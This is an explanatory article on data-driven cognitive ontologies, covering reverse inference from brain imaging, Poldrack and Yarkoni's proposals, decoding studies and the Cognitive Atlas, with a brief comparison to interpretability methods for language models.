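# Data-driven cognitive ontologies built from activation patterns in brains and language models

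## What is a cognitive ontology, and why would anyone derive one from recorded activity?

A cognitive ontology is an explicit description of the mental processes that a science of the mind assumes to exist and the relations between them. For example, it might state that working memory is a kind of memory and that a store for speech sounds is part of working memory. Most such descriptions come from psychology, and many of their entries began as names for laboratory tasks. Since the early 2000s, neuroscientists have tried to check these descriptions against recordings of brain activity, and some have tried to build new ones from the recordings. In 2025 and 2026, researchers first attempted something comparable with large language models, the neural networks behind AI chatbots, whose internal activity can be recorded in full.

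### Entities and relations

Philosophers use "ontology" for the study of what exists, or for the things that a particular theory postulates. *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2016) uses a related sense from computer science, in which an ontology is a formal record of the entities in a domain and the relations between them. Its model is the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of cell parts and biological functions that a consortium of biologists began in the late 1990s. Each entry has an identifier that stays the same even if biologists rename the thing, and links between entries specify how they are related. One link records that rough endoplasmic reticulum "is a" endoplasmic reticulum (a system of membranes inside the cell), and another that endoplasmic reticulum "is a" cytoplasmic part. A program can infer from these links that rough endoplasmic reticulum is a cytoplasmic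 part, so nobody has to enter that fact separately.

"Part of" is a different relation from "kind of". If working memory is a kind of memory, it must have whatever properties all memory has. In Alan Baddeley's theory of working memory, an acoustic store is part of the phonological loop, the component that holds words in mind for a short time. The store is not a kind of loop, so a fact about loops in general need not hold for it.

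The simplest ontology is a taxonomy, which *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) describes as the special case in which broad categories contain narrower ones. BrainMap, a database of published imaging results, used a taxonomy that Poldrack reproduced in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). Under "cognition" it listed attention, language, memory, music, reasoning and a few other categories, with language split into orthography, phonology, semantics, speech and syntax. A taxonomy like this doesn't show which processes supply input to others, or which experiments measure which processes.

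A cognitive ontology can be a theory of which cognitive states there are or an agreed vocabulary for naming them. Klein (2024), in *Cognitive Ontology*, separates these two senses and distinguishes both from a more abstract debate among philosophers over whether minds consist of processes, states or modules. Laboratories that adopt one vocabulary can pool their results more easily, but they can all still be wrong about the mind. People who want to derive an ontology from recorded activity are looking for a theory, though they need a shared vocabulary to derive it.

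### Constructs, tasks and contrasts

Working memory is a construct, an unobserved process or ability that researchers infer from behaviour or activity, and they disagree about what it is. Poldrack and Yarkoni quote four published definitions, including one of working memory as the active maintenance of a limited amount of information and another of it as a hypothetical system that gives other processes access to the information they need.

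A task is a procedure researchers use to measure a construct. In the Sternberg task, a participant sees a short list of digits or letters, waits, then reports whether a single probe item was on the list. In the n-back task, items appear one after another, and the participant responds whenever the current item matches the one n steps earlier. Researchers commonly call both "working memory tasks".

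A contrast is a comparison between two conditions of a task, meant to isolate one process. The Sternberg task allows several. Subtracting activity on short lists from activity on long lists should leave the activity that grows with memory load. Comparing similar-sounding items with dissimilar ones is supposed to isolate the phonological loop. Comparing trials on which the probe was on the list with trials on which it was not may have more to do with decision than with memory. The construct changes from one contrast to the next even if the participants, instructions and scanner stay the same. The Cognitive Atlas, an online catalogue of mental concepts and tasks, therefore ties each concept to particular contrasts and never to a task as a whole.

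Subtraction works only if the added step leaves the rest of the task unchanged, an assumption psychologists call pure insertion. This assumption is often false. Poldrack and Yarkoni note that as the list in a Sternberg task grows, some participants may start to feel bad about failing, in which case the "memory load" contrast also reflects emotion and motivation.

The labels are applied even more loosely. In *Apples and oranges*, Van Stee (2025) observes that "working memory" covers studies with the n-back task, the Sternberg task and the Wisconsin card-sorting task, in which participants must discover a sorting rule that changes without warning. Other laboratories label results from the same card-sorting task "task switching". A meta-analysis that groups studies by label will therefore pool contrasts that have little in common and separate identical ones. Whether the n-back task measures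 working memory at all should be an empirical question, and there is serious doubt that it does. Yet Poldrack and Yarkoni found 99 abstracts in PubMed, the index of biomedical literature, with the phrase "N-back working memory task", which presupposes that it does.

### What the recordings contain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the main source of brain data for this subject, tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each a few millimetres across. Computing a contrast between two conditions produces an activation map, with one number per voxel for how strongly the signal differed between them. A whole-brain map can have more than 200,000 of these numbers. Because the signal is slow and most psychological processes take milliseconds, each map combines everything that happened during an episode of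 mental activity.

Published articles usually print a table of peak coordinates rather than the full map. These are the positions where the difference was largest within the areas that passed a statistical threshold. Gorgolewski, Varoquaux and colleagues (2015) point out in *NeuroVault.org* that such a table omits the shape and extent of the active area, as well as any effect too weak to pass the threshold in a single study, even if it recurs in every study. The large databases still hold coordinates because those are what articles printed.

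Language models are much easier to record than brains. A model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises that list layer by layer. Researchers can read every number exactly, on any text, as often as they like. Single neurons, the obvious units to study, tend to be hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated kinds of text. A neuron here is one hidden unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, which transforms the representation of each word separately.

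Many researchers therefore prefer features. A feature is a direction in the model's activation space, that is, a fixed weighted combination of activations, and people can often read it as one concept. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is a direction from a large learned dictionary and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and also penalises having many non-zero strengths, so only a few features out of many thousands are active at once. The network attaches no names to them. A person, or another model, looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes one.

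Neurons and features are units of activity, but a unit can be active during a task without the task depending on it. Language model researchers can test for dependence by ablation, which means removing or replacing the activity of chosen units and seeing what behaviour the model loses. The set of components that causally produces the behaviour on a given task is called a circuit. fMRI only records brain activity, so neuroscientists who want evidence of what a region is needed for have to study patients with brain damage or use methods that stimulate the brain. Finding a circuit for one task is not enough to identify a capability, which is something the model can reliably do across a range of tasks.

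### Grouping the rows of a table

A researcher can lay out either kind of recording as a table, with one row for each unit (a voxel, a region, a neuron, a feature), one column for each task or input, and an activation level in each cell. Each row is that unit's response profile. Clustering algorithms group rows with similar profiles. In k-means, a common method, the analyst first chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the rows, assigns each row to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Factor methods, such as independent component analysis, instead find a small number of underlying profiles whose weighted mixtures approximate every row, so one unit can belong partly to several groups. Neither kind of method uses the names of the tasks, so the analyst has to work out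 afterwards what, if anything, each group is for.

K-means returns whatever number of groups, k, the researcher specifies, which makes choosing k awkward. Chang, Yarkoni and colleagues (2012), in *Decoding the Role of the Insula in Human Cognition*, applied k-means to 1,252 voxels in the right insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the outer surface of the brain. They grouped the voxels by their correlations with the rest of the brain in people who were resting rather than doing tasks, but the procedure is the same. They tried every k from 2 to 10 and scored each result by how far apart the groups lay relative to the spread within them. The best value ranged from 2 to 5 in individual participants and was 3 for the participants as a whole, which agreed with earlier divisions of the insula.

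### Inferring a process from activity

Most imaging experiments begin with a mental process and measure the brain's response, which gives an estimate of P(A | M), the probability of activity A when process M is engaged. Reasoning in that direction is forward inference. (The neuroscientist Henson (2006) used the phrase for something else, the use of distinct activity patterns to choose between rival cognitive theories.) Reverse inference goes from the observed activity to the process that is probably engaged, and needs P(M | A). Bayes' rule connects the two:

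P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) / P(A)

P(M) is the prior, the probability that the process is engaged before anyone looks at the activity. P(A) is the base rate of activity in the region, which expands to P(A | M) × P(M) + P(A | not M) × P(not M). A researcher who knows only how often memory tasks activate a region cannot infer memory from activity there, because the inference also depends on P(A | not M), how often everything else activates it.

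Poldrack examined an inference that many neuroscientists would have thought safe, from activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, to language. He centred a cube 20 millimetres wide on a point there that earlier work had linked to processing the sounds and meanings of words. He then counted results in BrainMap, which in September 2005 held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
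|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1 per cent) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5 per cent). With a prior of 0.5, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085), or 0.69, that a comparison involves language if the region is active. The Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds, is about 2.3. By a common convention, anything between 1 and 3 is weak evidence.

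A prior of 0.5 is also rather generous. Researchers tend to use reverse inference when a region is unexpectedly active in a task that was not designed to engage the process in question, and the prior should then be lower. With a prior of 0.2, the same Bayes factor raises the probability only to 0.36. BrainMap's coders classified more than half of the comparisons that activated this "language area" as unrelated to language. Poldrack found that the Bayes factor rose to 4.5 with a 4-millimetre cube and fell to 1.7 with a 40-millimetre one. But the part of the frontal lobe that researchers often equate with Broca's area has roughly the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so ordinary inferences of this sort give fairly weak evidence.

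The inference is even weaker for regions that respond to nearly everything. If a region is active in 95 per cent of tasks that engage some process and in 90 per cent of tasks that do not, observing activity there raises a prior of 0.5 only to 0.51. Because P(A | M) cannot exceed 1, activity can never raise the probability of a process by more than a factor of 1/P(A). For a region with a base rate of 0.9, that limit is 1.11, however reliably the process activates it.

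The insula is the standard example. Its upper front part is active in virtually all tasks that involve pursuing a goal, according to Chang and colleagues, and researchers have connected the front of the insula with pain, awareness of the body, error monitoring, sustained attention and the sounds of words, among other things. In 2011 a *New York Times* opinion piece reported that sixteen people showed insula activity when they heard or saw a ringing iPhone, and concluded that they loved their phones. In a reply signed by 44 other neuroscientists, Poldrack wrote that up to a third of all imaging studies find insula activity. His lecture slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, give a figure of up to 20 per cent for some insula voxels. At either rate, insula activity alone is poor evidence of love. Both figures are well below "virtually all", presumably because studies report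 differences between conditions, which cancels out any activity the conditions share.

### When the labels are part of the problem

Poldrack's counts depended on someone first sorting the 3,222 comparisons into language and not language. He regarded this as the main limitation of the analysis, since BrainMap's categories were much coarser than the theories psychologists were testing. His table has two possible explanations. The region may have several unrelated functions, one of which is language. Or it may have one function, such as putting items in order, that many language tasks and some other tasks require, in which case "language" is the wrong category in which to look for it. Both explanations would produce the same counts, so sorting more comparisons into the same two categories would make the percentages more precise without showing which explanation is right.

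This worry predates the large databases. In 2005 Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued that the same brain regions are activated by processes that any traditional theory would separate, such as naming pictures, reading braille and judging whether words rhyme. The most radical response, as Klein describes it, was that psychology is like alchemy before chemistry, with most of its categories wrongly drawn. Others reply that nobody should have expected each region to have only one process, so overlap alone does not discredit the categories.

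Checking labels for cognitive capacities against the brain can be circular. Francken, Slors and Craver, in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (2022), observe that scientists often decide whether two tasks use the same capacity by asking whether they engage the same neural mechanism. Scientists then need a way to decide when two mechanisms count as the same, which is another classification problem. Language model researchers face a similar difficulty when they label a model's activity with the names of benchmarks, the standard tests that people wrote with human skills in mind.

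Researchers can compute an average activation map for any label, good or bad, so sorting activity by a set of categories will not by itself reveal that the categories are wrong. Can researchers instead sort the activity first and name the groups afterwards?

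## What did Poldrack and Yarkoni propose?

In their 2016 review, Poldrack and Yarkoni proposed that researchers pool results from thousands of imaging experiments, write down their theories of mental processes in a form a computer can search, and use the results and theories to correct each other. They did not think it would be enough to sort brain activity first and name the groups afterwards. They were optimistic about databases, but much less optimistic that one could settle what the parts of the mind are.

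### One label for each region

Price and Friston had made a bolder proposal in 2005. (According to OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, the current use of the term "cognitive ontology" largely dates from their paper.) They reasoned that a region's fixed anatomical connections must limit the operations it can perform, even if its contribution to a task depends on the other regions it interacts with. So if a region is active in many tasks that seem to have nothing in common, psychologists have probably described the tasks too narrowly. They proposed giving each region a label abstract enough to cover every task that activates it. They suggested "sensorimotor integration" for the posterior lateral fusiform area, on the underside of the brain, because all the tasks that activate it seem to require combining perceptual and motor information.

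Labels like this remove the problem of reverse inference, because activity in the area always indicates sensorimotor integration, and a task that requires sensorimotor integration should always activate the area. But if nearly every task requires it, the base rate is high and observing the activity adds very little information.

Overlap between tasks can also be explained without changing the psychological categories. Figdor (2011), in *Semantics and Metaphysics in Informatics*, notes that the list of brain structures may be too coarse, rather than the list of processes too fine. In his lecture slides *Inferring mental states from imaging data*, Poldrack considers why researchers have linked the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, to errors, conflict, pain, attention and the sounds of words, among other things. All of these may affect breathing or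 arousal, and the region may respond to that. Different neurons within the region may have different functions, or the same neurons may have different functions depending on activity in the rest of the brain. It may also be that the processes on the list are not really distinct, or that psychologists have divided the mind in the wrong places, and only these last two possibilities would require a new ontology.

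Poldrack also asks what would have happened if phrenologists had used fMRI. They inherited a list of mental faculties from eighteenth-century psychology and assigned each one a place in the brain. With a scanner, they could have run a suitable task and published what one slide calls "Neural Evidence for Suavity", and the activation map might even have replicated.

### What a single experiment cannot show

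Poldrack and Yarkoni's argument for databases starts from two obstacles that individual experiments face. The first is that pure insertion fails even for very simple additions to a task. Suppose participants watch a series of images in one condition, and in another they also press a button whenever a new image appears. Subtracting the first condition from the second should isolate the planning and execution of a movement, but people who have to respond to images will probably pay attention to them differently, which also changes activity in visual areas. Researchers know about this problem, yet Poldrack and Yarkoni found more than 1,800 papers in PubMed with "working memory task" in the title or abstract.

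The other obstacle, reverse inference, would remain even if subtraction worked perfectly. Suppose a task engaged working memory and nothing else, and reliably activated the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes. Activity in that region would still not show that someone is using working memory.

Psychologists rarely make the corresponding mistake with reaction times. People respond more slowly when they have more to remember, and also when the picture on the screen is small. Psychologists don't conclude that small pictures burden memory, because they know enough about the two situations to see that the causes differ. Researchers lack that background knowledge for most brain regions. The fMRI signal also roughly adds up over time, so anything that keeps a region active for longer will increase its measured activity. Frontal activity that accompanies slow responses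 may therefore be a result of the slowness rather than its cause.

Neuroscientists would like to find selective associations between tasks and brain regions. According to *Cognitive neuroscience 2.0* (Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues, 2010), an association is selective when a task consistently activates a region and many other tasks do not. In the notation of reverse inference, P(A | M) must be high and P(A | not M) low. Poldrack argued in *Mapping Mental Function to Brain Structure* (2010) that brain imaging should look for these associations. An ordinary experiment compares only a few conditions, so it can estimate P(A | M) but provides almost no information about P(A | not M).

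Small experiments can also make regions look more selective than they are. In 2010 a typical study had 15 to 20 participants and a strict statistical threshold, so it would detect only the largest effects. The resulting map shows a few isolated spots, and a reader may take the blank areas as evidence that nothing happened there. Neuroscientists sometimes treated the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, as more or less synonymous with fear. Yarkoni and colleagues report that when researchers pooled the published studies, the amygdala was at least as active for disgust as for fear.

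Poldrack and Yarkoni regard this second obstacle as practical. Nothing in principle prevents inferring mental states from brain states, but no laboratory can run enough different tasks to justify a strong claim about what one region does. They allow that narrower claims, such as that a certain pattern in someone who is reading indicates that the person is decoding letters, might be feasible without a huge database.

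### Pooling the literature

Databases let researchers compare far more tasks than any laboratory could run. BrainMap, whose staff coded each experiment by hand, had more than 100,000 activation coordinates from over 2,600 studies by the time of the review, but its coders could no longer keep up with the literature. In 2011, Yarkoni and colleagues introduced Neurosynth, a program that automatically extracts the words and the tables of coordinates from published articles. It held far more data than BrainMap, with over 360,000 activations from more than 10,000 studies, but the data were worse. They are unreliable for any one article, and the program cannot determine for certain whether a coordinate marks an increase or a decrease in activity.

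With this much material, researchers can estimate both directions of inference. The insula work by Chang, Yarkoni and colleagues shows why that is useful. Nearly every kind of task activates the upper front part of the insula, but in the reverse direction, activity there most strongly predicted task switching and response inhibition (holding back an action). Poldrack and Yarkoni suggest that the region performs a function basic to goal-directed behaviour, which would explain why so many other tasks activate it. The forward results alone could not have supported such a specific hypothesis.

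Neurosynth's reverse inference is still an inference to words, because it estimates the probability that an article uses a term, given that the article reports activity at some location. That probability depends on which topics neuroscientists like to study and what they call them. An article that uses "task switching" counts the same whether or not its experiment isolated that process.

Researchers can also search a database for latent structure, a small number of underlying patterns that account for many maps of brain activity. They can find patterns in the activity and match them to tasks, or find topics in the text and match them to activity. Poldrack and Yarkoni describe examples of both and find the results plausible. The last use they describe for databases is decoding, in which a program called a classifier learns from labelled examples to predict what a person was doing from a map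 of their brain activity.

### Testing the constructs themselves

In 2010, Lenartowicz, Kalar, Congdon and Poldrack used decoding to test the part of an ontology that covers cognitive control, the umbrella term for processes that keep behaviour in line with goals. They took four labels for its supposed components (response selection, response inhibition, working memory, and task or set switching) from an earlier text-mining study that had counted which terms appear with "cognitive control" in PubMed. They collected experiments with these labels from BrainMap and tested whether they could predict each experiment's label from the reported activity alone.

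If two labels refer to processes with different neural systems, a classifier should be able to tell their activation maps apart. If it can't, the labels may be two names for one process, or at least one of them may not refer to a process.

Response selection, the choice of one action from several, had the best results. Figdor contrasts it with task switching, one of the labels that did less well. Lenartowicz and colleagues concluded that response selection probably exists as a distinct process, and that the less successful labels may refer to functions that are "manifest only in the minds of cognitive scientists".

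This conclusion seems too strong. Figdor argues that when researchers cannot predict a label from brain data, the most likely explanation is that they have used it for poorly matched tasks. The standard measures of response selection include choice reaction tasks and the Simon task, in which people respond to one feature of a stimulus and must ignore its location. These tasks may resemble one another more than the tasks called task switching do. She adds that researchers should first check whether the result for response selection was an accident of a small sample. If she is right, the classifier measured how consistently laboratories use a word, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the process exists.

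Activity in the upper front insula pointed most strongly to task switching and response inhibition, two of the labels that did worse than response selection here. A reverse inference can be statistically sound even when the inferred label doesn't refer to a single process.

### Decoding tasks from the whole brain

The BrainMap test used published coordinates. Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson (2009) gave the first large demonstration of decoding from full activation maps in *Decoding the Large-Scale Structure of Brain Function by Classifying Mental States*. They had maps from 130 people, each of whom had done one of eight tasks, including rhyming, reading, classification and working memory. They trained classifiers on some of the people and tested them on others. The best classifier identified the right task 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. Even a classifier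 restricted to voxels where activity fell during the tasks was right 50.8 per cent of the time, so the information was spread widely over the brain.

They also trained a small neural network to do the same job. It took activity at about 2,000 locations as input and had to pass everything through six hidden units before choosing one of the eight tasks. Those six numbers are a compressed description of each person's brain activity, containing whatever the network needed to tell the tasks apart. Poldrack and his co-authors then tried to connect this description with mental processes. They listed which concepts from a preliminary ontology each task involves, writing R(c, t) = 1 if concept c is part of task t and 0 if not. If H(t, j) is the level of hidden unit j on task t, the two tables combine as

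L(c, j) = Σₜ R(c, t) × H(t, j)

which gives every concept c a position on each of the six dimensions. This is an early attempt to arrange mental concepts by brain activity rather than by definition. Eight tasks are far too few for it, though. Any two concepts that occur in exactly the same tasks get exactly the same position, whatever the brain is doing.

The classifier's mistakes could also be informative, since it should confuse tasks that rely on similar processes. In the breakdown in Poldrack's slides, the classifier put 38 per cent of the people doing one task, 28 per cent of those doing a second and 23 per cent of those doing a third into the same wrong category, but it never put anyone from that category into any of the other three. A shared process should produce some confusion in both directions, whereas a bias towards one category could easily come from the classifier itself or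 from unequal numbers of participants. Each person did only one task, so differences between tasks were also differences between groups of people.

In 2013 Poldrack and colleagues published a larger version using 482 maps from 338 people, covering 26 contrasts. The data came from OpenfMRI, a public archive of imaging studies. Poldrack and Yarkoni report an accuracy above 50 per cent, while Poldrack's slides, from when the paper was still under submission, give 47 per cent for whole-brain maps. Both figures are far above the roughly 4 per cent expected from guessing if all 26 contrasts were equally common. The researchers also compressed the maps with independent component analysis, and accuracy stopped improving at about 100 components. This suggests that the classifier relied on the balance of activity between large networks rather than on fine local patterns.

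The confusions in this study are better evidence than those of 2009. In many cases the classifier systematically mixed up similar tasks from different studies. We would not expect this if it had learned to recognise a particular group of participants or a particular experimental design. Poldrack and Yarkoni infer that it was detecting general cognitive features of the tasks. This seems right up to a point, but two versions of a task may also share the same kind of pictures and button presses, which the classifier could have detected too.

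In *Decoding Cognitive Processes from Functional MRI*, Koyejo and Poldrack used the same 26 contrasts to predict the mental processes behind each task, which is harder than predicting the task itself. Since one map often reflects several processes, their classifiers could give each map several labels. The list had 22 processes, from vision and speech to working memory and emotion regulation. The classifiers predicted many of them fairly accurately, especially those that occurred often in the data. However, people had decided beforehand which processes each contrast involved. A classifier trained on their labels can show that maps with the same label have something in common, but it can't propose a process that is missing from the list.

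### Against both pure routes

Despite these successes, Poldrack and Yarkoni reject the idea of deriving the list of mental processes from functional units found in brain data. An algorithm that divides the brain into networks optimises some measure of fit to brain activity, and nothing in that measure favours networks that match psychological processes. They think it almost certain that the networks and processes will not match. Nobody expects to find a single gene for working memory, and Poldrack and Yarkoni see no better reason to expect a single region or network for it. fMRI is also slow, so if two mental processes use the same operations in a different order, with differences of milliseconds, their maps may look the same.

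Poldrack and Yarkoni are about as critical of the top-down route, which takes constructs such as working memory from psychology and searches for their locations in the brain. This route depends on reverse inference, and psychologists do not agree on the constructs. Poldrack and Yarkoni cite the psychologist Walter Mischel's joke that psychologists treat each other's theories like toothbrushes, because no self-respecting person wants to use someone else's. Textbooks recommend settling such disagreements with a critical experiment, but it is very hard to find one that led psychologists to abandon a theory.

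Other things being equal, Poldrack and Yarkoni prefer a psychological model that maps onto biology, even if it is more complicated. They imagine a model with one parameter that explains 92 per cent of the variance in some behaviour, and another with eight parameters that explains 93 per cent. The usual statistical criteria would clearly favour the simpler model, since the seven extra parameters explain only one more percentage point of the variance. But if each of the eight parameters corresponds cleanly to a well-defined biological variable, while the single parameter correlates vaguely with activity all over the brain, they think the eight-parameter model is probably more useful to science.

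The example somewhat favours their argument because the biological model also predicts slightly better. Choosing it means giving up only simplicity, which leaves open how much accuracy a researcher should give up for a neat mapping onto biology. Eight parameters with known biological counterparts are much more useful for studying how the brain produces the behaviour, but someone who only wants to predict behaviour has no obvious reason to agree with Poldrack and Yarkoni.

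There may also be no eight-parameter model. A biologically accurate replacement for working memory might be a long list of separate mechanisms that no psychologist could use. Poldrack and Yarkoni agree with an old argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor that a vague higher-level description can be worth keeping even if a lower-level one could in principle replace it. The only real test of a new framework is whether it is more productive than the old one, and nobody can run that test until someone has proposed the framework. They say they know of no algorithm for distinguishing a concept that has outlived its usefulness from one that remains useful but has no viable biological replacement. Researchers will have to decide case by case, and they will sometimes disagree.

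Poldrack and Yarkoni think there is very likely no single right answer to what the basic parts of the mind are. Human cognition is so complex that any description short enough for people to read will leave a lot out, and what it should leave out depends on what the reader wants to use it for. An analyst who has to choose the number of clusters, k, before clustering faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

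### Why write an ontology down at all?

Poldrack and Yarkoni think a formal ontology is worth building even if no ontology is uniquely correct, because they suspect that many disputes in psychology are about words. For example, personality researchers have long debated whether the essence of extraversion is positive emotion, sociability or sensitivity to reward. If they are applying the name to different but overlapping behaviours, the debate is like arguing over whether aquamarine is a shade of blue or green.

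A formal ontology could expose this kind of misunderstanding. The Cognitive Atlas, which Poldrack's group had started for this purpose, links concepts to the contrasts that measure them. With such links for every concept, a program could list which contrasts measure both of two concepts and which measure only one. Two researchers who disagree about whether some component belongs to working memory could each enter the tasks they have in mind and might find that they differ only in how broadly they apply the term.

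Some disagreements would remain, and the data matter more for those. For example, when people stop themselves from making a habitual response, one theory holds that an active inhibitory process suppresses it, while another holds that an alternative response outcompetes it. The theories predict different patterns of similarity in behaviour and brain activity across a large set of tasks. With enough well-labelled data, researchers could compute which prediction fits better. Brain activity would then help them choose between two ontologies that people had written. This is less ambitious than deriving an ontology from scratch, but researchers would not have to guess afterwards what an unlabelled group of voxels is for.

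Poldrack and Yarkoni predicted that within a few years researchers would be able to upload raw data to central platforms and query thousands of datasets through such ontologies. Poldrack was later more cautious about where the categories would come from. In the abstract of an October 2016 talk, posted on the website C4TBH (2016), he asks whether existing ontologies are adequate and whether data could produce new ones. Two years later, Varoquaux and colleagues, including Poldrack, were still working on how to combine maps from very different experiments. They describe a conflict between finding what such experiments have in common and saying precisely what any one region does.

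He returned to the question in 2018 or later, in an interview on Brain Inspired, a podcast about neuroscience and AI. According to the host's summary, researchers can now predict brain responses fairly well, at a coarse level, from the task or function a person is engaged in. But the everyday list of mental processes they use for those predictions has changed little since William James wrote about attention and consciousness in the nineteenth century. Data-driven methods may help revise the list, though people will still have to decide how to divide up the mind.

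## What does the Cognitive Atlas contain, and what has it been used for?

Poldrack's group began building the Cognitive Atlas, an online catalogue of mental concepts and tasks, in 2008. Poldrack, Kittur and colleagues (2011) described its design in *The Cognitive Atlas*. Three of them compiled the first 800 or so terms by hand from publications in psychology and neuroscience, and other researchers can propose additions. The list is not based on clustering of brain data.

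Existing vocabularies covered cognition poorly. PubMed's official index terms had six entries under "cognition": awareness, cognitive dissonance, comprehension, consciousness, imagination and intuition. PubMed expanded a search for "sublexical route", a term from the psychology of reading, to include routes of drug administration.

### Concepts, tasks and relations

A mental concept in the Atlas is a construct that some psychological theory postulates. It may be a process or a representation, and contributors don't have to decide which. A task entry describes a procedure's conditions, its indicators (whatever the experimenter records, such as response time) and its contrasts. In the Stroop task, for example, participants name the ink colour of a printed word. The word names the same colour in the congruent condition, a different colour in the incongruent condition and no colour in the neutral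 condition. The usual contrast is incongruent minus congruent.

Poldrack and colleagues keep concepts and tasks in two separate ontologies with links between them, because people disagree about them to very different degrees. Nearly everyone agrees on what the Stroop task is. Whether it measures inhibition is a matter of theory. These are the main relations:

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| is a | declarative memory is a kind of memory |
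| part of | memory retrieval is part of declarative memory |
| preceded by | memory consolidation is preceded by memory encoding |
| measured by | conflict processing is measured by incongruent minus congruent in the Stroop task |
| descended from | a newer version of a task descends from an older one |

"Measured by" links a concept to a contrast because links to whole tasks would barely distinguish the concepts. For example, the text-mining study behind the four cognitive control labels found no task that the literature associated with cognitive control alone. Every task associated with it was also associated with working memory, response inhibition or another of the labels. Atlas entries may not always follow this design. A 2014 review, *Interdisciplinary perspectives on the development, integration, and application of cognitive ontologies*, quotes an Atlas statement that the pattern comparison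 task measures processing capacity, with no contrast specified, though this may only be shorthand.

### Baddeley's theory as a set of entries

Poldrack and Yarkoni use Baddeley's theory of working memory to show how the Cognitive Atlas represents concepts. Phonological working memory and visuospatial working memory each have an "is a" link to working memory. The central executive, which directs attention, and the episodic buffer, which combines information from different sources, are parts of working memory. The phonological store and the articulatory loop (silent rehearsal) are parts of phonological working memory, and the visuospatial sketchpad is part of visuospatial working memory. Each concept can have a definition and a reference to the publication it came from.

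The Atlas then connects the theory to something measurable. Its entry for the Sternberg task has two conditions, lists of similar-sounding items and lists of dissimilar ones, and two indicators, response time and accuracy. The difference between the conditions is the phonological similarity contrast. If people hold words in mind as sounds, they should confuse similar-sounding words more easily, and so respond more slowly or make more mistakes. A "measured by" link records the claim that this contrast reflects the phonological part of working memory.

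It isn't obvious which concept to link to the similarity contrast. Poldrack and Yarkoni link it to the acoustic store in one passage and to the whole phonological loop in another. Both could be right, since the store is part of the loop, but then researchers can't use the contrast to tell which of them is responsible for an effect. Entering a theory in the Atlas makes such ambiguities easier to see but doesn't test the theory.

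### Why psychology is harder to catalogue than cells

The Cognitive Atlas was modeled on the Gene Ontology, which is far larger. By the 2016 review, the Gene Ontology had entries for more than 26,000 biological processes, nearly 10,000 molecular functions and over 3,600 cell components. Like the Atlas, it was written by people, with curators entering every term by hand. Biologists had also linked the entries to specific proteins and RNAs in over two million annotations. A program can use these annotations to find which biological processes turn up unusually often in a set of genes from an experiment.

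The Atlas's "measured by" links connect concepts to experimental contrasts, but psychologists often disagree about whether a contrast isolates the concept it is meant to measure. Annotations in the Gene Ontology refer instead to molecules that a laboratory can isolate. Poldrack and Yarkoni think it highly unlikely that geneticists will decide in 20 years that they were wrong about the four bases of DNA. Major psychological concepts, however, go in and out of favour fairly regularly, usually without any experiment having refuted them. It is also unclear whether working memory is more basic than cognitive control, or whether "perception" is more than a collective name for vision, hearing and the other senses. Curators of the Atlas therefore can't count on a discovery to settle whether a concept should be deleted.

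Procedures are easier to agree on. The Atlas describes tasks rather abstractly and leaves out the particular stimuli, responses and instructions. A parallel project, the Cognitive Paradigm Ontology (CogPO), records these. It grew out of the taxonomy that BrainMap's coders were already using to classify published experiments by such details. The details can matter for theory too. In a task-switching experiment, for example, the time people have to prepare for a switch affects which processes are engaged. Poldrack and Yarkoni hoped to link CogPO to the Atlas so that a researcher could look up a mental process and find the exact procedures said to measure it.

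### Size and upkeep

In 2011 the Atlas had 708 concepts and 196 tasks but fewer than 900 relations, and its creators considered most of the definitions starting points for experts to improve. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* (Menuet, Meudec and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 800 concepts and 700 tasks, so most of the growth was in tasks.

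In July 2026 the Cognitive Atlas was still online under Poldrack's leadership. Its home page gives no totals and refers to its grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in the past tense. The concepts listed as "recently updated" run alphabetically from "abductive reasoning" to "activation level", which looks more like the start of an index than a record of recent work. Visitors can still submit terms through a form, and programs can read the contents but not change them. The Atlas now seems to be a stable reference work, with little sign of the large community of contributors its founders hoped for.

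Many researchers use the Atlas as a word list. *The Experiment Factory*, a collection of ready-made behavioural experiments, lets users look up experiments by the concept they are supposed to measure, such as risk seeking. *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization* (2025) removed non-psychological words from Neurosynth's 1,334 terms by keeping 124 that also appear in the Atlas. Beam and colleagues took part of their 1,683-term lexicon from it before deriving domains from the imaging literature. Fewer projects use the relations between terms. The ATHENA toolkit, described in *Automated, Efficient, and Accelerated Knowledge Modeling of the Cognitive Neuroimaging Literature* (2019), uses the "is a" hierarchy. When a term occurs in an article, the toolkit also counts every broader term above it as present.

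### Decoding processes instead of tasks

The most ambitious use of these vocabularies is to label brain maps with mental processes and train classifiers to predict the labels. Koyejo and Poldrack took 22 processes from the Atlas, and experts refined the list. Their 479 maps averaged 3.5 labels each. They scored each prediction by dividing the number of labels it shared with the true set by the number of distinct labels across both sets. Their best classifier averaged 0.44, compared with 0.12 for a baseline that guessed labels according to how common they were. Predictions erred towards common labels, and vision was more than 20 times as common as spatial attention.

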